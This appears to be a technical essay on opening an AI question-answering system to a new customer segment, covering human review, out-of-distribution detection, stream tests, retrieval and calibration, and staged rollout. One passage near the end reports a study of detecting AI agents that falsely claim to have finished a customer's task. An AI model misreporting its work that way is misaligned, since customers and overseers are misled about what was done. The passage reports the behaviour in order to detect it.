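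Simply knowing that AI can be wrong may do little to help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) warns that judges and lawyers may see AI as infallible, and training could correct that belief. But the physicians in Pakistan had been trained to question AI output, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

### False assurance and local knowledge

Critics worry that a duty to review can make an unreliable system look safe. Williams argues that courts tell lawyers to check AI-assisted work carefully despite little evidence on how often the tools fail, how badly, or how easily a reviewer can notice. The legal system therefore relies on review without evidence that it works. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) adds that lawyers who routinely delegate work may lose the skills they need to check it.

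The best argument for human review is that people sometimes know relevant things that the model doesn't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic advice, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they made better use of additional information. Other judges did worse and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

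Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone. They concluded that the participants' own knowledge probably explained part of the result, since some may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combining people with AI likewise produced gains when people were better at the task than the AI.

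People don't automatically have that advantage in an unfamiliar segment. In a study by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), cited by Recchia and colleagues, people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on out-of-distribution examples in three tasks. A Canadian accountant could immediately recognise an American tax rule in an answer to a Canadian customer, but a reviewer from the company's American team might approve it, giving the customer even more reason to trust the wrong answer.

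## Detecting unfamiliar queries and combining the remedies

A reviewer who knows Canadian tax law can correct the answer to a Canadian's query only if the system sends it to the reviewer, so the system has to detect that the query comes from an unfamiliar segment. Detection works well when the subject or wording changes sharply, but it fails when a familiar question has a different correct answer in the new segment. Even a good detector does not measure how many answers are wrong, so a company still needs labelled queries to decide which answers to release.

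### Distance from known queries

The most direct check turns each query into an embedding and measures its distance from the nearest home-segment queries. The system flags a query if its distance exceeds that of 95% of home queries, so it also flags about 5% of home queries. Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries come from new customers and the check flags 45 of those 50. It also flags about 48 of the 950 home queries, so more than half of the flags are false alarms.

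"Unfamiliar" here means unlike the company's own data. Determining whether a query is unlike the model's training data is harder, because training on huge web collections has blurred that boundary, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out.

Distance is also a poor guide to errors. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (*SHIFT-JEV*, 2026) tuned decision models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on four tasks, then tested them on others, including banking requests, financial tweets and exam questions. Distance alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, while many exam questions resembled the familiar ones but got confident wrong answers. When the researchers added distance to the score that decides whether to abstain, the smaller model exceeded its error limit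 in 20 of 81 tests, up from 16, and the larger in 19, up from nine.

### Classifiers for out-of-scope requests

A chatbot that sorts messages into fixed categories can also have a category for requests it does not cover. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage system of this kind in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. A small classifier assigns each message to a category, and software measures how poorly the message matches known ones. If the mismatch is large, a language model with 8 billion parameters chooses among the three most likely categories and "out of scope". To train that model without any out-of-scope messages, the researchers paired ordinary messages with three wrong categories and labelled each combination "out of scope".

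The test used real messages from a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When every message went to the language model, the model found 70% of the out-of-scope messages, up from 40% before training. But about half of the messages it labelled out of scope were requests the dialogue system covered. On public data from three chatbots, for a mattress shop, a supplements shop and a gaming company, the two-stage system found between 74% and 84% of out-of-scope messages.

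Models tuned for one profession may need such a check even more. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) gives the example of a mental-health model that connects unrelated questions to mental health. The paper proposes a detector that measures how many of the model's internal units it must switch off before the answer changes. The method limits the rate of false alarms, but that does not guarantee it catches most unfamiliar queries.

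An out-of-scope classifier can catch only some of the errors that arise in a new market segment. If a Canadian asks an American tax assistant when a tax return is due, the classifier would be right to accept the query, because the assistant covers that type of request, but the customer could still get the American date.

### Tests on a stream of queries

One unusual query is weak evidence of a new segment, but a run of them is much stronger. A *CUSUM* test (short for "cumulative sum") adds up the evidence as queries arrive:

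$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

Here $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which query $t$ exceeds the home average on some signal, such as distance, and $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. With $k = 0.5$ and an alarm level of 8, queries with an average $z_t$ of 2 add an average of 1.5 each and set off the alarm at the sixth query.

Saeed and colleagues simulated streams that began to include other queries after 200 familiar ones. When all the later queries were on a new subject, or were requests that often had no suitable option, CUSUM tests on distance or on the system's risk score detected 97% to 100% of the switches, after an average of 2 to 13 queries. The test on distance did about as well when only half of the later queries were new. They simulated no share smaller than a quarter, so a segment that starts at 5% of traffic would probably take longer to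 detect.

These tests missed almost every case in which familiar kinds of query arrived in new proportions, with detection rates of 0% to 1%. A chi-squared test on the model's chosen categories works better. Suppose 20% of home messages concern refunds, so a batch of 50 should contain ten. If it contains 20, the statistic is

$$\frac{(20-10)^2}{10} + \frac{(30-40)^2}{40} = 12.5,$$

well above 3.84, the usual limit for a single test with two categories. In the simulations, a test of this kind detected 95% of the changes in proportion for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 queries. It also raised a false alarm in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams. In most cases the new proportions did little harm to accuracy, so an alarm is a reason to label some answers, not proof that the system is failing.

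An alarm also doesn't indicate how strict the new threshold should be. On exam questions, with errors limited to 10% of accepted answers, almost every stream exceeded the limit when the threshold stayed the same. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm helped, but 44% of the smaller model's streams and 84% of the larger model's still exceeded the limit.

A batch of unlabelled queries can at least show how much home data remains relevant. The reweighting method by Lin and colleagues gives each home example a weight $w_i$ for its resemblance to the new queries. The *effective sample size* is

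$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the earlier example, with three weights of 3 and six of 1, the effective sample size is 225/33, so the nine examples provide about as much evidence as seven equally weighted ones. If 1,000 home examples had an effective sample size of only 20, the company would have little evidence for setting a threshold. A high value is less informative because it shows only that the queries look alike.

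### Country, product and other customer data

An account often records the customer's country, language and product, so a company may not need to infer the segment from the text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) tests how much such divisions matter. Seegmiller and Preum sorted real English prompts by date, by location and by how early and how often people used a chatbot. For each pair of groups, they trained one model on the first group and another on the second. Both models then answered prompts from the second group, and GPT-4o judged which response was better.

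| Groups differed in | Similarity of prompts (1 = identical) | Model from the other group lost | Model from the other group won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Two random samples of the prompts had a similarity of 0.96. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different dates, yet the model trained on the wrong group lost twice as often. Part of that difference may come from the study design, because both models trained on the earlier prompts in the comparison by date, while in the other comparisons their training prompts came from different groups. The models were also small, and losing a comparison does not mean an answer was false. Still, the result is a reason not to use measured similarity to decide which customers need separate testing.

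Account data can be wrong too. A Canadian resident may ask about an American tax return, and a traveller's internet address may indicate the wrong country. When the rule depends on location, the system should check whether the query names a place and ask the customer if that place conflicts with the account data.

### Familiar questions with different answers

Customer data matters most where the text gives no clue. If $x$ is a query and $y$ its correct answer, the probability of seeing both is

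$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

A new segment can change which queries arrive, $P(x)$, or which answers are correct, $P(y \mid x)$. Distance checks and stream tests use only the queries and the model's responses to them, so, like the reweighting method, they would miss a change in the rules alone, such as Queensland's rule about plugs. Better embeddings cannot solve this, because the missing information is not in the text.

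In a test close to this situation, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from familiar questions, so that every available answer was wrong. The distance check flagged none of these questions, because their text had not changed. The rest of the system held back about 40% of the answers, but for the larger model the share ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs. To find such errors reliably, a company needs labelled answers from the segment or a rule that uses the customer's location.

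### How the remedies affect one another

Adding retrieval changes how a model's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, corrected the stated confidence of three large models using labelled answers they had given without documents. The models then answered questions that require several facts, with up to three rounds of retrieved passages. The correction improved calibration after one and two rounds, but after three it was worse than no correction for all three models.

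This is probably because the models were right much more often with documents. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right 50% of the time without documents and 85% of the time with them. The old correction would still turn 0.9 into 0.5, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject the answers given with documents even though their accuracy is above it.

The same experiment shows why a company should track more than the accuracy of accepted answers. The system answered when confidence reached 0.7 and otherwise fetched another passage, up to three times. For GPT-OSS-120B on the harder set of questions, the correction raised accuracy among accepted answers from 50% to 80%. But the share of questions answered fell from 91% to 36%, and the share answered correctly fell from 46% to 29%. Always fetching all three rounds and answering every question would have gotten 62% right. The passages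 came from a prepared set that included the needed evidence, so a live search might do worse.

Training a model to refuse can also invalidate a threshold set earlier. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of refusal training on models that use retrieval. One increased unnecessary refusals and the other reduced them, but better refusals did not reliably improve calibration or accuracy. A team should therefore set the threshold on the complete system, after the last change to the documents, search or model.

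Retrieval can also mislead reviewers. In the CORA study, physicians usually abandoned a correct answer when they thought a source supported the system's wrong one. An American tax page retrieved for a customer in another country could pass the sufficiency check, raise the model's confidence and then convince the reviewer. Three checks that each stop 70% of errors would let through about three of 100 errors if they failed independently, but 30 if they all failed on the same answers. Showing reviewers the customer's country and the passage's date, and asking them to search separately, should make the checks less dependent on one another, though this advice is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

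### A worked example with 1,000 queries

All the figures in this example are invented. Customers in a new segment send 1,000 queries, and the model alone gets 250 wrong. The company then adds retrieval, with documents that cover 700 of the queries. The model now gets 8% of the covered queries (56) and 40% of the other 300 (120) wrong, for a total of 176 errors.

A sufficiency check then sends 240 of the 300 uncovered queries to reviewers, who catch 70% of the 96 errors in them, leaving about 29. The automatic answers still contain 80 errors: 56 on covered queries and 24 on the 60 uncovered queries that the check missed. The company then sends the 100 least confident automatic answers to review, and these contain 40 of the 80 errors.

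| System | Answers reviewed | Automatic errors | Errors left after review | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| With retrieval | 0 | 176 | 0 | 176 |
| With the sufficiency check as well | 240 | 80 | 29 | 109 |
| With the confidence threshold as well | 340 | 40 | 41 | 81 |
| The same, but reviewers catch 40% | 340 | 40 | 82 | 122 |

Even with both checks, 40 of the 660 automatic answers are wrong. Their accuracy is about 94%, so the system would miss a 95% target.

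The reviewers' catch rate also determines whether the reviews are worth their cost. Suppose again that an error costs as much as five reviews. With a 70% catch rate, the 340 reviews prevent about 95 errors, which saves the cost of 476 reviews. With a 40% catch rate, they prevent about 54 errors, which saves the cost of 272 reviews, less than the 340 carried out. The company could instead write documents for half of the uncovered queries and skip review. If the model did as well on those queries as on the other covered ones, 128 errors would remain.

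The example is optimistic because it assumes that the sufficiency check never flags a covered query and that reviewers never make a correct answer wrong. Of the 340 reviewed answers, 204 are correct. If reviewers made 10% of those wrong, as in the CORA study, they would add about 20 errors.

### What a combined system achieved

The full system built by Saeed and colleagues combines a distance check, stream alarms, thresholds and retraining, but has neither retrieval nor human reviewers. Before retraining, they compared its abstention rules with a simpler set that had one threshold and no distance check. The full rules exceeded a 10% error limit in four of 27 tests for the smaller model and six for the larger, compared with five and three for the simpler rules. Applying the stricter of two thresholds to every query gave the fewest failures, three and two, but reduced the larger model's coverage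 from 60% to 53%. The researchers found that rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

They then retrained the models on labelled queries from each new task and set new thresholds using 160 more labels per task. On requests to a general assistant, the system accepted 45% of the smaller model's answers and 67% of the larger model's, with error rates below 5%. On financial tweets, it accepted five answers from the smaller model, two of them wrong, and 22 from the larger, six of them wrong. It accepted no answers to banking requests. Zheng and colleagues proposed a similar sequence for financial text, which checks for severe shift before applying the confidence threshold, but did not build it.

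### Opening a new segment in stages

These results suggest an order of work for a new segment. Experiments directly support the need for labelled examples, but the order of the stages is an inference that none of the studies discussed here tests as a whole.

The company first labels a sample of several hundred real queries, collected for example from local support staff or a partner. People who know the segment write or check the answers. This step comes first because no unlabelled test can detect that a correct answer has changed. The sample also shows which documents are missing.

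Detectors also need labelled examples from the setting where they are used. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied a detector for AI agents that wrongly claim to have finished a customer's task. Its AUROC was 0.69 when it was transferred between simulated airline and retail service. With 50 to 100 labelled examples each of true and false claims from the new setting, the AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

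The team can test the complete system on incoming or recorded queries without showing customers the answers. It can then set the threshold with retrieval switched on and count how many answers would go to review. Because no customer is waiting, it can also change the documents and repeat the test. It should set aside some labelled queries for a final check, since repeatedly adjusting the system on the same sample makes it look better than it is.

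At launch, reviewers check every answer, so the company admits only as many queries as they can handle. Full review exposes confident errors that a threshold would let through, but the system can look too accurate if reviewers miss errors. In the invented example with retrieval, 176 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of them would record about 70 errors, so the system would appear to be 93% accurate instead of 82%. Dividing the recorded errors by the catch rate on planted errors gives a better estimate of 175 (70/0.4). That estimate would be too high if reviewers often rejected correct answers, so an outside expert should recheck some of the answers.

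The company ends human review gradually, starting with groups of answers that have met its accuracy target, such as answers to questions about one product in one province with current documents. For a 95% target, the earlier calculation requires 93 checked answers with at most one error. The team should fix the number of tests in advance, because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A group whose true accuracy is exactly 95% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests on separate samples.

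Random audits continue after release, because customers, laws and products change. A stream alarm should lead to more audits at once, since labels take time to collect. If the audits show that accuracy has fallen below the target, the group returns to full review until the company has found the cause and tested the repair on new queries.
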